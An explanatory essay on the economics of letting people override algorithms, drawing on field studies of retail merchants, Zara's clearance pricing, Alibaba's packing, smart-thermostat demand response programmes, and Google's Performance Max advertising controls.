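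In some tasks, an AI can outearn a person by only a limited amount. If a person is right 90% of the time and every correct answer earns the same, a perfect AI can earn only 1.11 times as much, so a premium of 10% is enough for the person to keep deciding however good the AI becomes. That premium would not be enough for someone who is right half the time, because a perfect AI would earn twice as much. The limit applies only to gains from accuracy. If an AI can make a hundred decisions in the time a person takes to make one, a person who insists on making every decision gives up nearly all of the output, even if they are always right.

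## Shops and warehouses where staff can override the algorithm

The laboratory participants paid for control out of their own earnings, whereas a shop manager who overrides a pricing algorithm mostly risks the employer's money. The employer could still gain from allowing overrides if staff have information that the algorithm lacks, or if they would otherwise ignore the algorithm. Field studies in retail and logistics have measured how overrides affect profits, revenue and working time.

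### Merchants who know more than the system

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended which parts each store should stop stocking, and merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could overrule it. The experiment covered 4,397 products that the tool had marked for removal from some of the chain's 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of those stores and left the decision to merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

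But the overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. The tool has little sales data for a new part, while a merchant may know that thousands of cars will soon reach the age at which the part wears out. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*) compared full automation with a system in which merchants could adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm. Overall, the merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92%.

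These merchants had process control, because they changed the algorithm's inputs, whereas the merchants in the 2020 study had outcome control. This may explain some of the difference in results. But the 2020 experiment also covered only products the tool had marked for removal, so merchants could override it only by keeping a product that was probably selling badly. Merchants in the 2025 experiment could improve forecasts for a much wider range of products.

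That experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. In the subgroups for which Kesavan and colleagues report override rates, merchants adjusted 72% to 82% of products, by an average of 12% to 17%. The table shows the average squared error of the forecasts, scaled by the number of stores.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
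| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The merchants reduced this error by 61% for growth products and made almost no difference for established ones, but only 521 of the products, about 3%, were in the growth stage. Merchants also improved the forecasts for products that earned the most money, perhaps because they took more care over them. They appeared to make forecasts for lower-margin products worse, but this effect was not statistically significant.

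The 20% of products that had earned the most in the previous year produced 97.3% of the net gain in profit from merchants' adjustments. These products accounted for 83% of the chain's gross margin, so most of the gain could be expected to come from them. But adjustments reduced profits on some of the products that earned little. If these results hold elsewhere, a retailer could get nearly all the benefit of its merchants' judgement by letting them adjust only the top-earning fifth of its products.

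### How well informed an override must be

A merchant who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse, because the adjustment adds errors of its own. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's change to the forecast. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the average squared error after the change is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

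The merchant's change helps only if Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η). The covariance is negative when they tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low.

Suppose an algorithm overestimates a shop's weekly umbrella sales by 10 in half of all weeks and underestimates them by 10 in the other half. Its average squared error is 100. The manager changes every forecast by 6, which leaves an error of 4 if the change is in the right direction and 16 if it isn't. A manager who guesses the direction at random will have an average squared error of (4² + 16²) ÷ 2 = 136, which is worse than the algorithm's. To match the algorithm, the manager must choose the right direction 65% of the time.

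If the manager can change each forecast by only 2, being right 55% of the time is enough. A tight limit therefore makes uninformed overrides do less harm, but it also wastes good information. A manager who is always right would reduce the average squared error to 16 with changes of 6, but only to 64 with changes of 2.

In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast error, but the covariance term reduced it by 4,130, so the merchants knew enough to improve the forecasts overall. That is not true of everyone who adjusts forecasts. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, an analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, finds that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when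 large.

Managers may also override a forecast for reasons that have nothing to do with demand. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes data from a large retailer whose managers improved forecasts when there was little sales history or conditions were uncertain. Their changes did harm when the managers were responding to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. For example, if a manager orders more umbrellas because a supplier has been complaining, the override isn't based on how many people will buy them.

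### Overrides from habit

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, had a system that recommended prices for its clearance sales, but many managers continued to price clothes much as they had before. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven of these sales between 2010 and 2013. Each country had one manager who set the prices, usually every week, and could override any recommendation. Some managers worked for Zara, in countries where it owned the stores, and others worked for franchise companies.

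Zara's price-recommendation system increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot in 2008. Managers earned more when they brought in more revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. But in the winter sale of 2010, Zara's own managers accepted only 61.0% of the recommended prices, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite similar resistance at a consumer electronics company, where experts were still overriding a new inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year.

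Zara's managers most often overrode the system to set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged from the week before, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Before the system was introduced, managers had usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two price levels to have fewer prices to set, and they seem to have kept doing this. The chance of an override was about 0.9 percentage points higher for every extra week that the stock would last.

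The system was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and can sell 70 of them at €50 or all of them at €30. The higher price leaves 30 coats unsold but brings in €3,500 instead of €3,000.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not measure how much revenue each override lost. Some managers may have known about a local holiday or trend that the system had missed, but such knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the overrides, because managers were much more likely to make them when a lot of stock was left.

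Zara responded by changing what managers saw on screen, without reducing their right to override. In 2011 it began to show them clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no detectable effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to the change among Zara's own managers.

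This estimate is uncertain because Zara introduced the new display everywhere at once, and its managers had helped design it. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed during those years. Managers across the company still rejected more than 30% of recommendations on average. Even so, showing managers how well they are doing may be a cheaper way to win their cooperation than giving them more control.

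Overriding also takes time, especially when there are many decisions to make. For each additional price level in a product group, Zara's own managers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, perhaps because merging price levels reduced their work. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to override with each additional level, and may have left the harder cases to the system.

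A firm can lose money without any bad overrides if its managers can't keep up with the algorithm's recommendations. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the University of Salzburg, reports that hotel managers found it difficult to adjust room prices because they received so many recommendations. If a price changes only when a manager acts, even a good recommendation has no effect when the manager is too busy to act on it.

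Managers may also do the opposite of what a system recommends. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

### Learning from workers' departures

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm prescribed which items workers should pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing overall. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too difficult or too much trouble to follow exactly, for instance because an order contained many items or oddly shaped ones. Workers then typically took a larger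 box.

Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that used machine learning to predict when workers would move a package to a larger box, and prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 by randomly assigning 782,360 packages to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

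Alibaba's old packing algorithm used the space in each box well but took too little account of the person filling it. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new algorithm could save the company more than $2.6 million a year. Larger boxes may cost more, but faster packing saves more than that.

Workers who depart from an algorithm's instructions can help their employer even when they slow the work, because their changes show where the instructions are impractical. But once an algorithm has learned from those changes, the employer has less need for workers to make the same corrections. Zhang and his colleagues wrote that AI should support work "while always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion". Their algorithm reduced how often workers had to use that discretion, but workers still changed the box for nearly a quarter of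 the targeted packages.

In a January 2026 video, Lokad, which sells supply-chain software, argued for building practitioners' insights into the software instead of letting them override its forecasts manually. Lokad has a commercial interest in that view, but the approach is a real option for employers. If a planner can explain once why umbrella sales rise before a festival, and the software can apply the explanation every year, the employer can use the planner's knowledge without giving the planner a permanent right to override.

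### Workers who can ignore the advice

An employer has more reason to seek workers' agreement if workers can ignore the algorithm's advice. The economist Kohei Kawaguchi studied this in a 2021 paper about a company that ran drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. His algorithm chose which drinks each machine should stock, then updated its estimates and choices after each week's sales. It increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average did not follow it, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

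According to another HKUST summary (2022), the workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, and they told the researchers that the main problem was the extra work. This objection differs from distrust of algorithms. Someone who has to carry unfamiliar drinks to a machine and rearrange its columns may reasonably decide that a small rise in sales is not worth the effort. An employer could address that by paying for the extra time, without giving workers any control over the algorithm.

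Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. This made the workers slightly more willing to follow its advice. High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the ordinary algorithm, but also more likely to follow the one that included their predictions. HKUST adds that including predictions had a larger effect on experienced workers and those with more freedom in their jobs.

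The workers' influence was probably temporary, because each week of sales gave the algorithm more data to weigh against their forecasts. If a worker's forecast carried as much weight as four weeks of sales, it would make up half of the algorithm's estimate after four weeks and a quarter after 12. The forecast is most useful when the product is new, which is also when the worker is most likely to know something the sales data does not show. But workers who agree to follow an algorithm because it includes their opinion may not realise how quickly that opinion loses influence.

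Companies may be willing to pay for this kind of involvement. Vending Market Watch, a trade publication, reports that the Japanese company 600 Inc. reached a provisional agreement to supply its Vending Hero service for 100,000 machines. The service uses past sales and feedback from the staff who restock the machines to recommend products, restocking quantities and routes. 600 Inc. says that the quality of this work varies considerably between experienced and inexperienced staff. Its customers may therefore value the feedback mainly as a way to share experienced workers' knowledge with new ones, which does not require giving workers the final decision.

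### What an employer has reason to pay for

Laboratory participants were much more willing to use a model if they could adjust it slightly, but a similar effect among employees benefits an employer only if the employer cannot get the work done without their agreement. Suppose an algorithm would raise profits by 6% if staff always followed it, but they follow it only half the time, so profits rise by 3%. If staff could adjust its output, they would use it 80% of the time, but their adjustments would cut the gain from using it to 5%. Profits would then rise by 4% (0.8 × 5%), so the employer would be better off allowing adjustments. An employer who could apply the algorithm without the staff's agreement would get the full 6%.

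Bypassing staff is much easier in some jobs than in others. A retailer can connect its pricing software directly to the tills, but someone still has to stock a vending machine. Employers who bypass their staff might find it harder to recruit or keep them, but none of the results above are about pay or resignations.

Employers have a better reason to allow overrides when staff know things the algorithm does not, because the employer benefits even if staff would have used the algorithm anyway. Removing staff discretion can then make results worse. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Managers had used their discretion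 to match cases to analysts, and they may have known things about both that the algorithm did not.

In the same experiment, suggesting a completion date for each case raised the share completed on time by about 4 percentage points. The agency could therefore use an automated system to set deadlines and leave assignment to managers. However, a case finished on time may still be handled badly, and a government agency does not risk losing customers to a competitor that automates more.

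The two car-parts experiments suggest that retailers would profit most by giving merchants control over a small share of products. A retailer that lets merchants override decisions about mature products may lose money to a rival that does not, but automating everything may produce worse results on new products and on those that earn the most. Once a system has enough data on a product, the employer may have no reason to let staff override it, either to win their acceptance or to use their judgement, unless conditions change in a way that the data does not yet show.

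However, new products keep arriving, so merchants can continue to have information that the system lacks about some products, even if it eventually learns everything they know about each one. This could sustain demand for human judgement under competition, at least until the system gets better data. If the parts retailer's system had repair records and the age of every car on the road, it might predict demand for a new part before the merchant had heard of it.

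## Home electricity: automatic thermostats with an override

An employer decides whether staff may override an algorithm, but an electricity company needs a household's consent to adjust its thermostat and has to pay to get it. Some contracts let the household override the adjustments and others do not, so the difference in payment measures how much households value that control.

### How the programmes work

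Supply and demand on an electricity grid must always match. On hot afternoons, when air conditioners push up demand, an electricity company can run expensive power plants that stand idle for most of the year, or it can pay customers to use less. Under a direct load control contract, it pays for the right to turn down or switch off a household's appliances when demand is high.

A household enrols, usually with its air conditioner or water heater, and receives a credit on its bill. When the grid is under strain, the electricity company calls an event, which may last several hours. In older programmes, a switch turns the air conditioner off for part of each hour (30 minutes in every hour is called 50% cycling). Newer programmes send a higher temperature setting to an internet-connected thermostat. If the contract allows overrides, the household can go back to its own setting, sometimes at a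 cost. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) describes a programme run by the New York company ConEd that paid $2.50 for each event a household took part in, and another $5 for taking part in all of them. The first override of the summer therefore cost the household $7.50 in lost payments, and each later one cost $2.50.

The table shows the terms of five of the eight largest American programmes in 2016, as Korting lists them.

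| Programme | Overrides allowed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Xcel Energy, Saver's Switch | None | $40 |
| Florida Power & Light, On Call | None | $21 for 50% cycling, $63 for 100% |
| Baltimore Gas and Electric, PeakRewards | 2 a year, except in emergencies | $50 for 50% cycling, $100 for 100% |
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), SmartAC | Unlimited, except in emergencies | $50 on enrolment |
| Southern California Edison, Summer Discount Plan | None, or 5 a year for half the payment | $80 for 50% cycling, $160 for 100% |

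Payments differ between companies for many reasons, including the climate and the number of events, so only the last row isolates the price of the right to override. A Californian household that accepted 100% cycling could receive $160 a year without overrides or $80 with five. The $80 difference comes to $16 per override if the household used all five, or $80 if it used only one. Households faced this price in a real market, but the company set it, and they may have valued the right at much more or much less.

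Most households turn such contracts down. Across 32 programmes in 2016, an average of 9.4% of eligible customers took part, with a range of 0.3% to 30.4%.

### What people want in return for giving up control

A household may refuse because it expects to be hot, or because it dislikes the idea of someone else controlling its home. Korting designed an experiment to separate these reasons. The 180 participants, all students at Cornell University, searched for words hidden in a grid of letters and earned $1 for each word they found. They had 30 seconds per puzzle but could pay for 60. The extra time stood in for air conditioning. It raised the average number of words found from 3.6 to 7.3, and participants were willing to pay an average of $2.66 for it.

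They then considered a contract that gave them an 80% chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being able to buy it. Korting asked what fixed price they would accept to avoid this gamble. Losing the option is as bad as paying the full $2.66 for it, so someone with no taste for control should accept about 0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53, or slightly more if they give small probabilities too much weight, as people often do. After allowing for that, Korting found that participants would pay $0.29 more than someone with no taste for control. She then doubled either the chance of losing the option or the stakes.

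| Version | Chance of losing the option | Expected loss | Control premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20% | $0.28 | $0.29 (17%) |
| Chance doubled | 40% | $0.56 | $0.53 (32%) |
| Stakes doubled | 20% | $0.56 | $0.59 (21%) |

The expected loss is the chance of losing the option multiplied by the option's value, which was $2.66 − $1.25 = $1.41 in the first two versions and twice that in the third. In all three, the premium was about as large as the expected loss, so participants wanted roughly twice the compensation that the lost time alone would justify. The percentages look smaller because Korting divides the premium by the whole price, most of which people would have paid anyway. On average across the three versions, 76% of participants had a positive premium.

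A random draw took the option away, so participants had no one to resent or distrust. The premium might be larger with a real electricity company, since surveys often find that customers do not trust theirs. But part of the $0.29 may be unrelated to control, because participants also overpaid by 8% to avoid a gamble that left them free to buy the time at a price they were willing to pay. Subtracting that error reduces the basic premium from 17% to 9%. Korting also excluded 137 people for careless or inconsistent answers, under rules she had mostly set in advance, so the result describes students comfortable with fairly difficult probability questions.

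Participants also said they valued an option they would not use. Korting gave them a hypothetical choice between a contract with no chance to buy extra time and one that let them buy it for two cents more than they had said it was worth. Both contracts should lead to the same result, but 70% preferred the one with the overpriced option. With real money at stake, however, this preference faded quickly once the price rose above what they would pay.

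In a choice experiment, people pick between imaginary electricity contracts, and researchers work out from their choices how much each feature is worth to them. For *Which Smart Electricity Service Contracts Will Consumers Accept?* (2016), Richter and Pollitt gave 1,892 British consumers eight such choices each. On average, people wanted to be paid £1.64 a month to let a company control their appliances remotely, but they wanted no significant payment for remote, automatic control by the household itself. They seem to object to losing control to the company rather than to automation.

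None of the contracts offered company control with an override, so £1.64 is the price of accepting company control as a whole. The right to interrupt that control is probably worth less to the average household. People wanted more, about £3 a month, to let the company share data that identified them. Preferences varied widely, and if they follow a bell curve, about one person in ten would accept company control without payment. A company that needs only a small share of its customers can therefore enrol them cheaply.

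*Is our everyday comfort for sale?* (Broberg and Persson, 2016), a web survey of Swedish households, found that people wanted up to thousands of kronor to accept a contract that restricted their heating and other electricity use in several ways. A thousand kronor was then worth roughly £80. *Peak Load Habits for Sale?*, which Broberg and Persson wrote with Brännlund, divides the burden on households into the trouble of using electricity at a different time and the loss of option value, which is the value of being able to use an appliance when it is needed. An override restores much of that option value, even for a household that never uses it.

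Some people would choose company control if it simplified their bill. In Ludwig and Winzer's *Tariff Menus to Avoid Rebound Peaks* (2022), 57% of a representative Swiss sample would probably sign up for direct load control with a flat price. Another 28% would accept prices that changed with the time of day and adjust their own appliances, and 15% would avoid both. Actual enrolment may be lower, because people can approve of a contract in a survey and never sign it. Only 9.4% joined American programmes, although the countries and contracts differ.

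### What households do with an override

Households often override automatic thermostat changes when they can. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that owners of Ecobee thermostats overrode 35% of direct load control events. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) reports that participants in a pilot by electricity cooperatives opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter ones.

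A company can give households effective control over their thermostats and still get much of what it pays for. *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* examined 403 thermostats in a 2019 programme at Southern California Edison. Overrides cut the savings in electricity for cooling by half, but reduced the programme's value for grid reliability by only 10%. The losses were greater in longer events, so a company might limit them by calling shorter ones. In *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, a simulation of winter events, residents overrode about 21% of the events, but electricity use at peak times still fell by 17%.

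People also override thermostats that follow schedules they set themselves. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered. The researchers offered a free smart thermostat to a random half of the households. The thermostat follows a schedule set by the household, and people can adjust the device by phone. Engineering models predicted that it would save 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of natural gas. Over 18 months, electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results rule out the predicted gas saving, but the electricity estimate is too imprecise to rule out the predicted saving.

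Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest that overrides were a reason. The average schedule was in line with official advice on saving energy, but households overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day, usually to make the home warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households that programmed the thermostat as the engineers had assumed did use 8% to 19% less gas than those without one. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose an energy-saving schedule might have used less gas with any thermostat.

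These overrides defeated the thermostat's purpose only if that purpose was to save energy. No temperature is correct for everyone, so a thermostat setting can't be judged right or wrong the way a forecast of a student's test score can. Someone who comes home cold and turns up the heating has information that the schedule doesn't include, like the person who knows about Professor Glotz's broken leg. The household may be getting what it wants for its money, even if the engineers and the electricity company are disappointed.

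People's knowledge of their own plans and comfort should stay useful longer than a merchant's knowledge of car parts, because plans and comfort change from day to day. But thermostats can learn some of it. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* (2021) proposes using thermostat data to design demand response events that suit each household better and succeed more often. Like Alibaba's packing algorithm, such a system would learn from overrides and give people fewer reasons to make them. Households could keep the right to override for years but use it less and less.

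Many people also do not want to make the decision each time. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which households received requests to cut their electricity use at randomly chosen times. Those with fully automated systems cut their use five times as much as those that had to act themselves, even if only by tapping an app. The app made no difference compared with adjusting appliances by hand. An override therefore works much better for a company than a request for approval. Both leave the household with the final say, but only the override still saves electricity when people are busy or forget.

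### One household with and without an override

Suppose a company calls ten events in a summer. A household would want $5 to put up with the loss of cooling on each of eight afternoons, and $30 on each of the two hottest days. Without an override, it would want 8 × $5 + 2 × $30 = $100 to accept all ten events.

Now suppose the household can override any event for a fee of $10. It will pay the fee on the two hottest days and put up with the other eight events, at a total cost of 2 × $10 + 8 × $5 = $60. Without the fee, it would override every event.

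A household that also dislikes losing control must be paid more. If it wants twice its expected loss, roughly like Korting's participants, it will sign the contract without an override only for $200. With an override, it chooses which events to accept, so we can assume that it wants no extra payment for losing control.

| | No override | Override for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed, no taste for control | $100 | $60 |
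| Payment needed, with a control premium | $200 | $60 |
| Company's cost after fees | $100 or $200 | $40 |
| Events in which the household uses less | 10 | 8 |

Allowing overrides saves the company $60 on the first type of household and $160 on the second, but the company loses the reduction in demand on the two hottest days. If that reduction is worth less than $30 a day, the company should offer the override to both types. If it is worth more than $80 a day, the company should offer the override to neither. Between those values, the company should offer it only to customers who care about control.

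Electricity is often scarcest on the days when households most want cooling. A company can resolve this conflict in its own favour by letting customers override the thermostat on ordinary days but not in emergencies. PG&E and Baltimore Gas and Electric already had such terms in 2016, and so did a Colorado programme that became well known in 2022.

### The Colorado lockout

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours. The customers belonged to its AC Rewards programme, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. The local television station Denver7 reported the event in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or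 79°F (about 26°C). He said they could normally override the thermostat's messages. Some customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C).

Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. Emmett Romine, a vice president at the company, stressed that customers had joined voluntarily and said this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not override the settings. Under the terms, customers could override the company's settings except in an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). But Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out.

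Customers had probably learned more about the contract from six years of working overrides than from its terms. Anyone who joined because they could always say no had misjudged how much control they were selling. They could override the thermostat on ordinary days, when Xcel could tolerate it, but not on the day they most wanted to.

In the following days, customers complained to Denver7 mainly about the lack of warning. One woman in an older Xcel programme had paid $99 for a repairman because she thought her air conditioner was broken, and others said they had never signed up for AC Rewards. Many said they could accept the events if they knew in advance. Romine agreed that communication was important and said the company was looking for ways to improve it. He did not offer to end the emergency lock, and said more events were possible if the heat continued.

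Korting's results suggest another remedy, replacing the lock with a high price. A household with a sick child could then keep its cooling, while most others would choose to go without. But Xcel would be less certain how much demand would fall, and in a real emergency a miscalculation could cause a blackout.

### Who pays, and whether the override survives

Xcel's programmes continued after the complaints. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, lists AC Rewards and Saver's Switch among the company's current offers. Saver's Switch had no override in 2016, so a company can run programmes that have an override alongside ones that don't for years. Xcel will probably also need both types, because it expects a shortage of generating capacity and plans to use such programmes to help cover it. In August 2025, it made an emergency appeal for customers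 to use less electricity because of hot weather and another power plant outage.

The company pays the household, but the money ultimately comes from people who buy electricity. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Commission Decision Granting Applications with Modifications* (December 2025) dealt with Xcel's application for a "virtual power plant", a programme that coordinates equipment in many homes to do some of the work of a power plant. The application included a budget and a method for recovering the cost. Regulated companies normally recover costs through customers' bills, so households that do not take part help to pay those that do, though they also gain if the programme costs less than building and running another plant. O'Connor adds that since 2011, federal rules have required some buyers to pay for reductions in demand at the market price of energy.

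This gives companies a clear reason to offer an override, but only to recruit customers. If they can enrol enough people without one, they have no reason to accept the savings lost to overrides. They also face little competitive pressure, because a household served by Xcel can leave AC Rewards but cannot buy its electricity from a rival with better override terms. That could change under the new programme, which works through aggregators, companies that sign up households and sell their combined flexibility. If several aggregators want to enrol the same thermostat, they could compete by offering the right to override it even in an emergency. An aggregator that did so would still have to deliver the promised reduction in demand, so it would need to enrol more homes or pay for its customers' overrides.

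## Online advertising: automated campaigns and the controls advertisers asked for

An electricity company needs a household's consent before it adjusts the thermostat, but Google removed settings from advertisers who were already its customers, then restored some of those settings over several years. Advertisers spend their own companies' money and can check the results every day, so if demand for control can change what a seller offers, it should do so here.

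### What advertisers once set by hand

When someone searches Google, the company runs an auction for the advertising space around the results. In a traditional search campaign, the advertiser chose keywords, which determined the auctions its ad could enter, and set a bid, the most it would pay for a click. A shop selling hiking boots might bid $1.50 on "waterproof hiking boots". It might also list "repair" as a negative keyword, so that the ad wouldn't appear to people who wanted their old boots mended. Ads on YouTube or other websites ran in separate campaigns, with their own budgets and placements (the sites and videos where the ads appeared).

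Performance Max makes most of these choices for the advertiser. Google opened it to everyone on 2 November 2021, describing it as a way to advertise from one campaign on Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover news feed and the Display network of other companies' websites (Google, 2021). The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal such as online sales, the text and images, and hints about who is likely to buy (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Performance Max*). The software then spends the budget wherever it predicts the cheapest and most valuable results, according to Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max*.

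Automated bidding is appealing because the predicted chance that a click will lead to a sale can differ for every search, and no employee could work it out in the instant before the ad appears. Suppose the boot shop will pay up to $30 in advertising for each sale. If the software predicts a 4% chance of a sale, a click is worth 0.04 × $30 = $1.20. If it predicts a 0.5% chance, the click is worth 15 cents.

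Overriding individual bids is therefore impractical, and advertisers can only give the software standing instructions, which is a form of process control. Google sells the advertising space and, through Performance Max, decides how much of each kind the customer buys. This also gives advertisers a reason to want control that the students in the forecasting experiments did not have.

### What Google removed and what it gave back

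Google kept keyword campaigns and presented Performance Max as an addition to them. But the new product replaced two older automated campaign types, Smart Shopping and Local. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Campaigns Available To All & More* (2021) quotes Google as saying that both would "upgrade to Performance Max next year".

PMG (2021), an agency that manages advertising for other companies, warned from the start that merging the channels would make forecasting, budgeting and reporting harder, especially for retailers used to detailed data. It added that practitioners would still have to create and manage the campaigns. Agencies earn fees from this work, so they would have reason to defend manual controls even if their clients did not miss them.

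Google took more than three years to offer full negative keyword controls for Performance Max. At first, advertisers could only use an account-level list that applied to all their campaigns. In September 2024, Google announced lists for individual Performance Max campaigns, which MediaPost's *Google Adds Negative Keywords To PMax Campaigns* presented as a response to advertisers' continuing complaints about transparency. Search Engine Roundtable had expected the feature in early 2022, according to its article *Google: Campaign-Level Negative Keywords For Performance Max In Beta* (2024). Google began releasing it to all advertisers in January 2025, as Akabas (2025) announced for the company in *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features*. Google then raised the limit from 100 negative keywords per campaign to 10,000, according to its *More goals and image controls coming to Performance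 Max*.

The table separates later changes that affect the core decision (which auctions to enter, how much to bid and how to split the budget) from those that only rule out marginal cases.

| Change | Date | What the advertiser gained | Effect on the core decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Max stops taking priority over Standard Shopping campaigns | October 2024 | A better chance of advertising products through the older type of campaign | None, but makes it easier to avoid |
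| Negative keywords for each campaign | January 2025 | The right to rule out listed searches | Edges only |
| Reports by channel | 2025 | Information about where the money went | None directly |
| Exclusions by age and gender | 2025 | The right to leave out some groups | Edges only |
| Exclusion of listed customers | 2026 | The right to stop paying to reach people who have already bought | Edges only |
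| Channel priorities and spending caps | October 2026 | A say in how much goes to partner sites and Display | Partial |

The first change surprised people in the trade. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Performance Max Won't Take Priority Over Standard Shopping* (2024) quotes Mike Ryan, who posted the news: "Google is making such healthy choices lately that I'm actually getting worried." This change may matter more than any of the exclusions, because advertisers who dislike the automated campaign can now run an older, standard Shopping campaign beside it without the automated one automatically taking priority.

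Reports make other controls more useful, though they give advertisers no power over the software. An advertiser who can't see how much of the budget went to Display has little basis for deciding whether to limit it. *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max* (Akabas, 2025) announced channel reports in April 2025. Advertisers needed those reports before they could sensibly use the caps that Google introduced 18 months later.

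In August 2025, Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025) announced negative keyword lists, more demographic targeting and room for more "search themes", phrases that suggest what customers may be looking for. The software can still bid on other searches. Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026* describes the exclusion of customer lists, along with more reports. Rijo (2026), in *Google opens PMax household income exclusions to select advertisers*, reports that in November 2026 Google was also letting a limited group of advertisers exclude any of seven household income brackets.

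Meanwhile, Google gave the software more places to spend advertisers' money. Google's *Access new inventory and channel performance reporting in Performance Max campaigns* (2025) credited advertisers' feedback for that year's improvements. In the same announcement, Google added ads on the navigation app Waze for American campaigns that promote physical stores, and said no extra set-up was needed. Google thus widened the range of choices it made for advertisers at the same time as it gave them a better view of their campaigns.

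### Where the new controls stop

The channel controls of October 2026 come closest to the core decision. An advertiser can mark a channel as low priority, so that it receives money only after the high-priority channels have received all they can use within the advertiser's targets. The advertiser can also cap a low-priority channel at a percentage of the average daily budget. The controls were still rolling out on 1 December (Nordqvist, 2026, *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels*).

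If the boot shop spends $200 a day and caps Display at 10%, or $20, Google still decides how to divide the other $180, apart from anything that goes to partner sites. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%* that Performance Max treats Search, YouTube, Gmail, Discover and Maps as a single setting, so the shop cannot put Search ahead of YouTube or limit YouTube to $50.

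Rijo (2026) notes in *Google Ads lets advertisers limit Display and partner spend by percentage* that Google also promises only its best effort to respect the caps. A cap that usually holds still gives advertisers effective control over spending on partner sites, and Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, says that Performance Max customers can set spending on search partners to zero. But an advertiser that must keep its ads off those sites, perhaps to protect its reputation, needs a guarantee that the cap will hold.

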